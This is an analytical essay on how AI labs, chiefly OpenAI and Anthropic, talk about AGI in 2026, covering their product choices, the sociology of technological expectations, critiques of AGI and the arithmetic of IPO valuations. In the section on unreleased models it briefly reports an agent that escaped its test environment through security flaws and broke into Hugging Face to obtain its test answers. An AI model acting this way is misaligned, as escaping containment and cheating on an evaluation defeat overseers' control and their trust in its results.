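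For a few months Altman also seemed unsure whether AGI had already been achieved. He suggested on the Big Technology podcast that it might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central reports. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks.

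By April OpenAI had closed Sora, even though Disney was a partner in it, according to Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*. OpenAI also abandoned a social network, according to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Altman told David Senra in August that the company had also given up Atlas and moved scarce computing power and staff to general knowledge work, scientific discovery and infrastructure. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) (roughly, "We overestimated how fast AI would change the world") translates that interview into Chinese.

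Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI closed Sora because its models belong to a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and the company could not sustain both. He said OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. It kept image generation, which is very popular in ChatGPT, because that runs on the GPT architecture. It continued the Sora research for use in robotics.

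Altman's explanation was more commercial. He said in July that Sora "would have been super successful" but that OpenAI needed its computing power for coding, according to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026). OpenAI had started far behind Anthropic in coding agents. Brockman told Kantrowitz that this was because OpenAI's models, despite having the best results in programming competitions, had never worked on a real company's messy code. He said OpenAI got serious about building training environments that resembled such code only around the middle of 2025. The company then began to merge Codex, ChatGPT and web browsing into one "superapp" for both office work and programming.

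In the same conversation, Brockman estimated that OpenAI was "70-80%" of the way to AGI by his own definition. He expected that within a couple of years it would have a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. His definition is easier to meet than the Charter's, which requires a system to outperform people and doesn't limit the work to computers.

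Altman's 2026 statement of principles for OpenAI hardly mentions AGI, as TechRadar noticed. But on 8 June he published three goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth, and give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". He published them at about the same time as the news that OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026).

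Brockman described a personal AGI to Kantrowitz as an assistant that knows a lot about its user, shares the user's goals and represents the user online. Much of that depends on memory, access to email and a good record of avoiding mistakes. A very helpful assistant could meet the description without outperforming anyone at their job. The term "personal AGI" therefore uses the name of a distant research goal for a product that a company could sell within months.

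Fortune reports that at the end of July, days after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict or control. In a calmer interview that week, transcribed in Chinese in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (roughly, "Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"), he said that AGI was very close because he found it hard to name things GPT-5.6 could not do. He still said that it could not keep learning as it worked or carry out complex physical tasks. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it could not keep learning either.

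OpenAI's leaders then made three statements about AGI in about ten days. In late August, TIME published *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a set of interviews with them. Afterwards, news sites reported Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. The Japanese site Ledge.ai put the forecast in its headline, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026). ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* points out that Altman made the forecast while OpenAI was losing executives, dealing with security problems and falling behind its rivals. On 1 September, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". On 3 September, Brockman ended the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

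Altman's forecast has until 31 December to come true. Even then it will be difficult to judge, because it concerns a system inside OpenAI, and the company decides what to call that system. His remark about marketing adds to the difficulty because it makes the forecast's terms less definite.

Astra was a large release, and OpenAI built it for general office work. In the demonstrations Axios describes, it formatted a legal contract, booked a tennis court, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return. At a preview for important customers, Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent things that matter, and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios (2026). But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. The omission matters more than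 it would at another company because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economic work.

Later in September OpenAI launched Dots for its more expensive subscriptions, and on 2 December it opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported in December that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for an instruction each time. Of everything OpenAI has released, they come closest to the "personal AGI" of June. They are also an ordinary consumer product that competes directly with Meta's Muse.

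### Why the labs sell products

Altman's account of these two years supports the view that products pay for the research. In the July interview he recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI was buying enormous amounts of computing power and worried that revenue would not keep up. Consumer apps and media were a hedge that could earn something from chips OpenAI had already contracted for if demand for AI itself grew slowly. Demand grew very quickly, and OpenAI dropped the apps and media. He now expects sales of AI to cover the cost of training, since even a modest margin on very large sales would pay for it.

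If that were the whole explanation, OpenAI would give its chips to whatever earned the most and keep any profitable product, even one that taught its researchers nothing. It would staff its products first and its research with whoever was left. Advertising fits well, because it is hard to see how ads in ChatGPT bring AGI closer except by funding it. Closing Sora fits too, even though Altman thought it would have succeeded, because a company with no interest in AGI would also close a video app if its chips could earn more doing something else. To use invented figures, a rack of chips might earn $100 a day making videos or $300 a day writing code, with plenty of customers for both.

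The products did not pay for the research, at least not by June 2026, when the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was still losing more money than it made. Investors covered the difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft could pay for AI research with the large profits from their older businesses, but they sell chat assistants and agents too, so companies evidently have reasons besides funding research to release such products.

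One such reason could be that products are steps towards AGI. A lab that worked this way would build its products on one main model and give its chips to the products whose use improves that model. Its researchers would work closely with the product teams, and its releases would become more general over time. Brockman described almost exactly this approach to Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI now needed feedback from real work to develop the technology further, and its researchers now thought about how people would use a model while they were still building it. Coding agents are the clearest example. OpenAI learned from them what its models could not do with real software, and it needs the same coding skills for the automated researcher.

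The decision to keep image generation and close Sora also supports this explanation, though image generation was popular enough to keep for commercial reasons. The robotics research is somewhat better evidence, because it earns little now. But Brockman was explaining a decision OpenAI had already made, and almost any product can be described as a step towards something as broad as AGI. When OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024, it wrote that models that could simulate the real world would be an important milestone towards AGI. Two years later, Altman described the consumer and media products as a hedge against slow revenue. Brockman still praised the Sora models, but he said developing them alongside the GPT series was too hard with limited computing power, and he admitted that OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. OpenAI may have learned from its research that text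 models were a better route. Still, its account of why a product matters for AGI has been a poor guide to whether OpenAI will keep the product.

Romero offers a more cynical explanation, that AGI is mainly a way to advertise the business. He argues that the industry used AGI to justify huge spending, and that by August 2025 its leaders were discarding it because it had become an embarrassment in Washington and on Wall Street. He gives this a 75 to 80 percent chance of being right. If he is right, we would expect executives to talk about AGI most when they had something to sell. Their companies would also spend more on launches and on serving customers than on long research projects, and their leaders would spend their time with customers.

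The timing of AGI talk often fits the theory that it is marketing. OpenAI announced "personal AGI" alongside its share filing and the "AGI era" alongside a new model, and Fortune reports that its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". But Altman told CNBC that the term was not very useful at the launch of GPT-5, when an advertiser would have used it most. Romero answers that dropping the word was also in the industry's interest. That may be true, but if using the term and dropping it both count as marketing, it is hard to say what Altman could have done to disprove the theory.

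How OpenAI uses its resources is better evidence than what its executives say, and it mostly counts against the idea that AGI is only advertising. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 went to research rather than serving customers. That share may well have changed, because serving a billion users takes a lot of chips, and OpenAI does not publish a current figure. Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs. There is less evidence about staff, but Altman told Senra that he put most of his own effort into research and computing power and left products to others. Brockman told Kantrowitz in April that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on training infrastructure. One would not expect these priorities from leaders who used AGI only as marketing, although a company that wanted only to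 sell the best models would also need to train them.

A mixture of the first two explanations fits OpenAI's record best. Its finances determined how many products it could afford to drop, and its focus on the main model determined which ones. Coding agents did well on both counts because they sell and help with research. The advertising explanation accounts for much of the wording, such as "AGI" in "personal AGI", but for very little of how OpenAI allocated its chips.

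### Models that stay inside the labs

A lab's releases don't show everything it has built. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July used an unreleased model. According to the July interview, the model chained several previously unknown security flaws to get out of its test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test it was taking. The public learned of this ability because of an accident. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic also depended on unreleased models.

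The delay between building a model and selling it may be getting longer. Altman told Axios that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace "from here on", and at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A lab that wants to automate its own research has another reason to wait, because chips serving a new model to customers cannot run the lab's experiments. One would expect a lab to use its strongest models internally first if products are steps towards AGI, and to sell them as soon as it could if AGI is mainly advertising.

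Secrecy can also make a lab look further ahead than it is. People who believed in January 2025 that OpenAI had an unreleased AGI were wrong, but no list of products could have proved that to them at the time. Outsiders can get better evidence from access to a lab's internal data, which METR had at Anthropic.

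## How can a shared expectation change what labs do?

Rival labs can't see OpenAI's unreleased models, so they have to order chips and hire researchers based on what they expect OpenAI to have in two years. OpenAI makes the same sort of guess about them. Sociologists have studied decisions like these since the early 1990s, mostly in fields other than AI.

### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente went to engineers' conferences and exhibitions to find out why they worked on one technology rather than another. He often found that they began with a promise, although the standard explanation was that engineers identify a problem and then solve it. He and Arie Rip studied membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. People at its conferences talked about the field as a train they might miss, and asked what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies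 had got.

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that people convert such promises into requirements. For example, if a few researchers say that membranes will transform the chemical industry, and a ministry believes them and funds a programme, the researchers then owe the ministry results. They agree on milestones, and the ministry judges later proposals by whether they help to reach those milestones. Foreign competitors notice the programme, conclude that the field must be real and start their own programmes, which the original researchers can cite when they ask for more money. One interviewee even treated van Lente's research as evidence for the field, telling him that membrane technology must matter if somebody at a university was describing its history.

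Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, call expectations "generative" because people use them to plan work, attract investment and assign duties. OpenAI's automated researcher is a recent example. When Altman announced target dates for it in October 2025, he gave staff, investors and reporters a deadline to ask about, and by the following September Pachocki had an answer for them. OpenAI might have done the same research without the announcement. The whole literature has this problem, since nobody can observe how membrane research would have gone without the promise.

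Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has demonstrated its value but investors must keep funding it. OpenAI is only partly in that position, because it has a very popular product and promises a different one. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started after leaving the company, is a clearer case. Investors valued it at $30 billion within a year, although it had nothing to sell.

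None of this means that promises come true. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, which introduces a group of scholars in this field, notes that early hype is often far out of proportion to the eventual results. Robert Merton, the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, used the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. A promised machine is different because belief alone can't make it work.

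Suppose, to use invented figures, that investors who see a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years would spend $100 billion on it, and that this sum does give a 10 percent chance. If they thought the chance was 60 percent, they would spend $2 trillion. If the larger sum gives a 60 percent chance, whichever belief investors hold turns out to be accurate. If it gives only 25 percent, the higher expectation is partly self-fulfilling but still far too optimistic. If AGI depends on an idea that more money can't bring sooner, the chance stays at 10 percent. Much of the dispute about AGI is over which of these cases is closest to the truth, a question that sociology can't answer.

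### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on his company's chips and predicted that it would double every year for a decade, from about 64 to about 65,000. He meant the number that made each component cheapest, which is usually smaller than the number that would fit. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of the forecast. Moore then revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The lithography expert Chris Mack recounts this history in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

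Companies came to plan by this curve. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describe laboratories that worked harder when a chip looked likely to miss the figure predicted for a given date. Manufacturers used the curve to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could yet make. Governments subsidised firms at risk of falling behind.

The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* why the industry needed such a target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. When one firm changes its step, others have to change theirs, so they must plan long before the new chip exists, without seeing most of one another's work. A shared target lets a toolmaker start designing for a future chip and trust that the other suppliers will be ready too. Mody adds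 that even the heads of chip companies felt bound by the law because they believed their partners and competitors were.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), by the historian Christophe Lécuyer, describes Moore's law as a tool for marketing Intel's chips and beating its competitors, as well as for driving research. Intel couldn't keep to the law's schedule unless other companies developed the right materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps. This strengthened Intel's position for decades. The chips also worked, which shows that a forecast can be both sales talk and a real engineering plan.

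Moore's law held partly because of the physics of transistors. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling. In the early 2000s, once transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres, electrons began to leak through them and engineers had to accept trade-offs. The industry wanted progress as much as ever, but each reduction in size now brought less benefit. Similarly, chipmakers had expected a new printing method, extreme ultraviolet lithography, as early as 2004, and in 2015 they were still waiting for it. Mack calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but his own account shows that it also depended heavily on the physical properties of silicon.

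The success of Moore's law is also easy to exaggerate. Mollick (2006) finds the praise for it hard to square with its performance, and Mody says that people kept reformulating it to preserve its accuracy. A law that people revise whenever it starts to fail will look more self-fulfilling than it was. Moore accepted the name only after the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", a remark van Gerven quotes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

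AGI lacks the features that made Moore's law useful for coordination. When a chipmaker fell short in 1988, both it and its suppliers knew by how much, but no supplier can work out from the word "AGI" what to deliver in three years. The closest equivalent in AI is the set of scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power used. A lab could use them to predict how much a larger model would reduce the loss before paying for it, and to notice if a training run was falling short. People's beliefs don't change these relationships, only whether somebody pays for further scaling, so the scaling laws are less self-fulfilling than Moore's law and a sounder reason to invest.

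### Deep hype

In the ordinary hype cycle popularised by the consultancy Gartner, expectations rise too far, disappointment follows and interest settles at a more sensible level. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI is instead a case of "deep hype", in which the promised transformation of civilisation has no fixed date, so nobody can check the promise in the present and disappointment can be put off indefinitely. Nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces are other examples.

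The argument depends on the assumption that a promise lasts longer if it is vague. A company that promises a new kind of insulin has failed if the insulin doesn't work, but a company that promises general intelligence can move from chatbots to coding agents to scientific assistants without admitting failure. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that leave the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Venture capitalists can profit from this uncertainty because they invest in companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously, and they encourage founders to overpromise.

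The best evidence for deep hype is that investors agreed in April 2025 to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, a record for a private technology company, even though researchers disagreed about what AGI means and whether it is feasible. Altman's forecasts have also varied conveniently. He has said that the world would go on "in mostly the same way" after AGI, and also that the price of many goods would eventually fall dramatically. But OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT to millions of people in April 2025, so investors can't have been betting only on AGI.

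A more serious weakness is that Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as infeasible, citing papers that doubted the methods of their day, the latest from 2025. That position was already contested, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made it harder to defend, though they don't refute it. The paper also misdates an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, when it had come out in March. The error matters a little because the paper presents the two events as a sequence that set off worldwide alarm.

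Some of the labs' promises can also be checked, because they had dates and numbers, and forecasters have scored them. The theory describes AGI as always just out of reach, which fits badly with Brockman's opinion in September 2026 that it had arrived. A defender could reply that the promise had shifted to superintelligence. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said something similar in January 2025, when he announced the Stargate data-centre project alongside President Trump. He said that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would follow.

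That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If delay shows that the promise was empty, and success shows that a fiction brought about the technology, then the theory fits every outcome. A more useful version would predict that labs replace dated promises with vaguer ones as the dates approach. Somebody could test this by listing every dated promise since 2015 and recording what the company said in the six months before each fell due. The few cases from 2026 are mixed. Pachocki said that OpenAI had its research intern on time, while Altman called AGI an irrelevant marketing term within days of news reports that he had forecast OpenAI would have it by December.

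### Critics of the goal and its origins

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The milestone is too abstract for anyone to say what reaching it would involve, but it would supposedly solve every other problem, so it takes priority over any other use of money. AI Now's best example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AGI solve it.

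The arithmetic behind such reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If AGI would be worth a thousand trillion dollars, then a project that raises its chance by one in a million is worth a billion. Anyone who finds that too little can assume a larger value for AGI, so the expected benefit can be made to exceed any ordinary cost. But the same arithmetic would justify spending a billion dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of an equally large disaster, so it doesn't settle whether a government should speed AI up or slow it down. AI Now answers that warnings of disaster help the industry too, because they make its products sound all-powerful. This is plausible when the warnings come from the labs, but much less so when they come from Sanders and Casar, who want to ban the product. Schmidt's remark shows that somebody made the argument, but not that it changed a decision about a power station.

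In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) say that "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it. They argue that a chatbot is good only at predicting words, but talk of AGI persuades people that it can do science or fill gaps in public services. In their view, the promise of future abundance then becomes an excuse to neglect present obligations. Altman, for example, has suggested a variation on basic income called "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing power.

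Their strongest evidence is political. They connect the promise of AGI with Stargate and with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1, so the promise evidently had limited influence. Some of their other examples, such as the California governor's hope that AI would help with traffic and homelessness, are about AI in general and don't depend on the idea of AGI. The premise about chatbots has also become less accurate. Models still learn to predict text, but "predicting words" no longer describes very well what a program does when it proves famous conjectures.

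In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which Hanna and Bender recommend, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the goal of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern. They argue that these movements inherited the ambition of twentieth-century eugenics to improve the human species, and that building a superior intelligence continues that ambition. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose, which is close to one of the six traps Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe.

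The personal connections are well documented. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), in which people upload their minds and spread to the stars, and early backers of AI labs such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn had supported the same circles. It is less clear what these connections imply, since a goal with disreputable origins may still be achievable, or even desirable, and many engineers at the labs have presumably never read the manifesto. People within the movements also disagree sharply about what to do. Goertzel opposes regulating AGI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants to stop its development.

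Gebru and Torres can explain why people pursued AGI when there was no money in it, which the commercial critics can't. Their explanation requires that those people sincerely believed in AGI, so it fits poorly with the theory that AGI is purely a marketing term, although critics of the industry often use both. Hanna and Bender cite Sutskever leading OpenAI's staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" as evidence of mysticism. It may be, but it is also evidence of belief, since no customers were present.

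### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Emails released during Musk's litigation show how OpenAI's founders talked about AI before they had a product. On 25 May 2015, about six months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a new for-profit company, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms could make him the dictator.

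These emails are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI adopted AGI as a slogan once it had something to advertise, though they do contain some salesmanship. Altman was writing to a very rich man whose money and name he wanted, and Sutskever was trying to win an argument. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". He seems to have sincerely expected AGI and also thought carefully about how to present the company to potential recruits.

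The emails are also good evidence that AGI is a framing that steers labs. Altman argued for starting a new lab on the grounds that AI would come anyway and that Google should not get there first. Without that expectation, OpenAI might not exist, or might have been a much more ordinary research institute.

### Testing for sincerity

An action is good evidence of a belief only if someone without that belief would expect to lose by taking it. Suppose a lab gives up $1 billion in sales for research that would be worth $20 billion if it led to AGI and nothing otherwise. If the lab puts the chance at 10 percent, it expects to come out $1 billion ahead. A lab that puts the chance at 1 percent expects to lose $800 million, so it would keep the sales. Real cases are rarely this clear, because most research at a frontier lab also improves something the lab can sell.

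OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft is some evidence that expecting AGI changes what a lab does. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's licence to end at AGI, a right worth nothing to anyone who thought AGI would never come, except perhaps to reassure staff and donors. But Microsoft was probably sceptical about AGI and asked for little in return. OpenAI would give up far more by keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that got close to AGI, but so far it hasn't had to.

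Private documents are most useful for judging what a lab's leaders believe when the writer wasn't asking the reader for anything. The best would be routine ones, such as the internal forecasts a lab uses to set its budget, because managers who plan around a date they don't believe in harm their own company. Lawsuits seldom make a full set of such documents public, because each side picks the ones that help its case. Those from OpenAI's early years also can't show what its leaders believe in 2026.

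Legal liability also gives executives a reason to be careful in public. Under American law, investors can sue over untrue or misleading statements in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an opinion in such a filing can count as an untrue statement if the company doesn't sincerely hold it. The usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares. A sentence about AGI in Anthropic's S-1 therefore deserves more weight than the same sentence on a podcast.

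Liability doesn't discourage every kind of exaggeration, though. Courts tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery", so a company takes little legal risk by promising to benefit humanity, but a real one by promising a particular ability by 2028. Companies also protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong, which encourages them to overstate dangers. A warning about superintelligence among the risk factors is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it, and a dated forecast in the description of the business would be much stronger evidence.

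Such tests can separate belief from sales talk, but they can't show whether the expectation fulfils itself, because that depends on what the money achieves rather than on what people believed. Cotra's simple model, in which progress on algorithms grows with the square root of research labour, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If enthusiasm about AGI doubled the number of researchers and computing power grew as before, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. If the enthusiasm also paid for more chips, progress would be faster still. In this model, the expectation brings AGI closer, but with steeply diminishing returns to hiring. We might not get a better estimate until investors lose interest. If funding fell sharply and models kept improving at nearly the same rate, the expectation of AGI would have mattered less to progress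 than either its promoters or its critics suppose.

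## How does the promise of AGI move money?

Investors had ordered close to $500 billion worth of Anthropic shares before the company began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, as Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*. That figure overstates demand, because experienced investors expect to receive only some of the shares they request in a popular offering and so ask for many more than they want. But Anthropic's sales in 2025 were $4.6 billion, so even an inflated total needs explaining. Hopes of AGI could explain it, and so could Anthropic's very fast sales growth.

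### A small chance of a huge payoff

In March 2026 OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab with that price would be worth $300 billion as an ordinary business and $20 trillion if it built AGI. An investor who goes by the average outcome would value the lab, in billions of dollars, at

(1 − p) × 300 + p × 20,000

where p is the chance that it builds AGI. This equals 852 when

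p = (852 − 300) / (20,000 − 300) = 552 / 19,700

or about 2.8 percent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than that should consider the lab cheap. If the ordinary business is worth $800 billion, AGI has to account for only the last $52 billion of the price, and a chance of about 0.3 percent is enough.

Such estimates are very hard to refute. An investor who gave the lab a 2.8 percent chance expected it to fail, so failure wouldn't prove the investor wrong, and nobody can rerun one company's history many times to find out whether the true figure was 2.8 percent or 0.28. Forecasts don't settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI far later than the labs do, but its figures still imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Split equally among five leading labs, that is 4 percent each, which is more than the price requires.

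The size of the payoff is at least as uncertain as its probability. With a payoff of $5 trillion, the break-even chance rises to about 12 percent, and with $100 trillion it falls to about half a percent.

The calculation also leaves out dilution, competition and delay, which would all reduce the payoff to today's investors. Labs pay for chips partly by issuing new shares, so today's investors might own only 60 percent of the company by the time it built AGI. Rivals might build AGI within months of it, and competition would then pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. This example assumes that competition halves the payoff. If AGI takes ten years and investors want a return of 10 percent a year, each dollar of payoff is worth about 39 cents today. Together these assumptions reduce the $20 trillion to about $2.3 trillion and raise the break-even chance from 2.8 percent to about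 27 percent. For the lab whose ordinary business is worth $800 billion, the break-even chance rises only to 3.4 percent. The chance of AGI needed to justify the investment therefore depends heavily on what the lab could earn without it.

It is also unclear who would own the gains. A government might tax a $20 trillion company heavily or take it over. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing.

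### What the companies raise and spend

Anthropic's accounts are the best guide to the sums involved, because the company has to publish them before it can sell shares to the public. It sent the regulator a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026, published the document on 26 October, and filed an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), with the first quarter calculated from the half-year totals.

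| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The company attributed the quarter's loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented on short contracts, which costs much more than computing reserved years ahead, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme.

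The loss that made headlines was far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that about $72.4 billion of it came from notes that convert into shares, and from similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Investors' optimism about Anthropic thus caused most of the reported loss.

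In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Six months later it sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Ingram instead counts $68 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private one. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

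Anthropic's reported value depends heavily on which shares are counted. Ingram gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value at the higher closing price, which implies about 13 billion. The larger count probably allows for dilution by including shares that employees and noteholders can still claim.

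OpenAI's accounts are still private. In June it announced that it had filed a confidential draft, which the regulator can review before the public sees it, and Parekh expects its shares to go on sale in 2027. The sums OpenAI has disclosed are similar in scale to Anthropic's. Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By Todd's count, the two companies' combined revenue reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, and Anthropic probably earned more than half of that.

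Anthropic itself has committed about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that about $121 billion of this will go to Google's cloud, and Parekh adds about $161 billion in five-year leases of Google's AI chips through the chipmaker Broadcom.

The large technology companies spend comparable amounts, mostly from the profits of older businesses. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect capital spending of about $200 billion that year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. By June, Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so even its profits were evidently not enough.

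This spending is weaker evidence of a belief in AGI than it looks. Amazon and Google rent computing power to other companies, so a data centre can pay for itself even if nobody builds AGI, as long as customers keep wanting AI. Meta has less of a fallback because it uses most of its computing power itself. Safe Superintelligence remains the clearest case of investors paying for the promise alone.

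### How much can revenue explain?

At the offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Ten times annual sales would be a generous but not absurd valuation for a large software company that was still growing. At that multiple, Anthropic would need sales of $150 billion a year to justify its price. It would reach that level in about six months if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, or in about a year and a half at 15 percent a quarter. So the price depends on much more growth, but it doesn't obviously depend on AGI.

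Anthropic warned investors in its S-1, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Growth had already fallen from 144 percent in the second quarter. Futurum Group also cautions that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $25, Anthropic counts the full $100, while a company reporting net would count $75.

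Investors and analysts mostly discuss the shares in terms of sales and costs. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, relays a Bloomberg report that some investors' main question was whether growth would hold up. Parekh reports that in late October, after Anthropic had shown investors its slower third quarter, some of them were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from an earlier $2 trillion. If the price had rested mainly on a small chance of an enormous payoff, one slower quarter should hardly have affected it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors may also treat revenue as a sign of which lab is ahead in the race to AGI.

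Gruber (2026), a technology writer, draws the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*. Writing in September about a draft that Reuters had seen, he argued that the share sale makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence". He cited a $42 billion loss in 2025 and $518 billion of planned spending on computing. But Parekh puts the 2025 loss at $7.7 billion, excluding the charge for convertible notes. Gruber also predicted that Anthropic would never claim in writing to be profitable. A month later, the company reported an operating profit for the second quarter in its S-1, though it had made a loss over the half-year.

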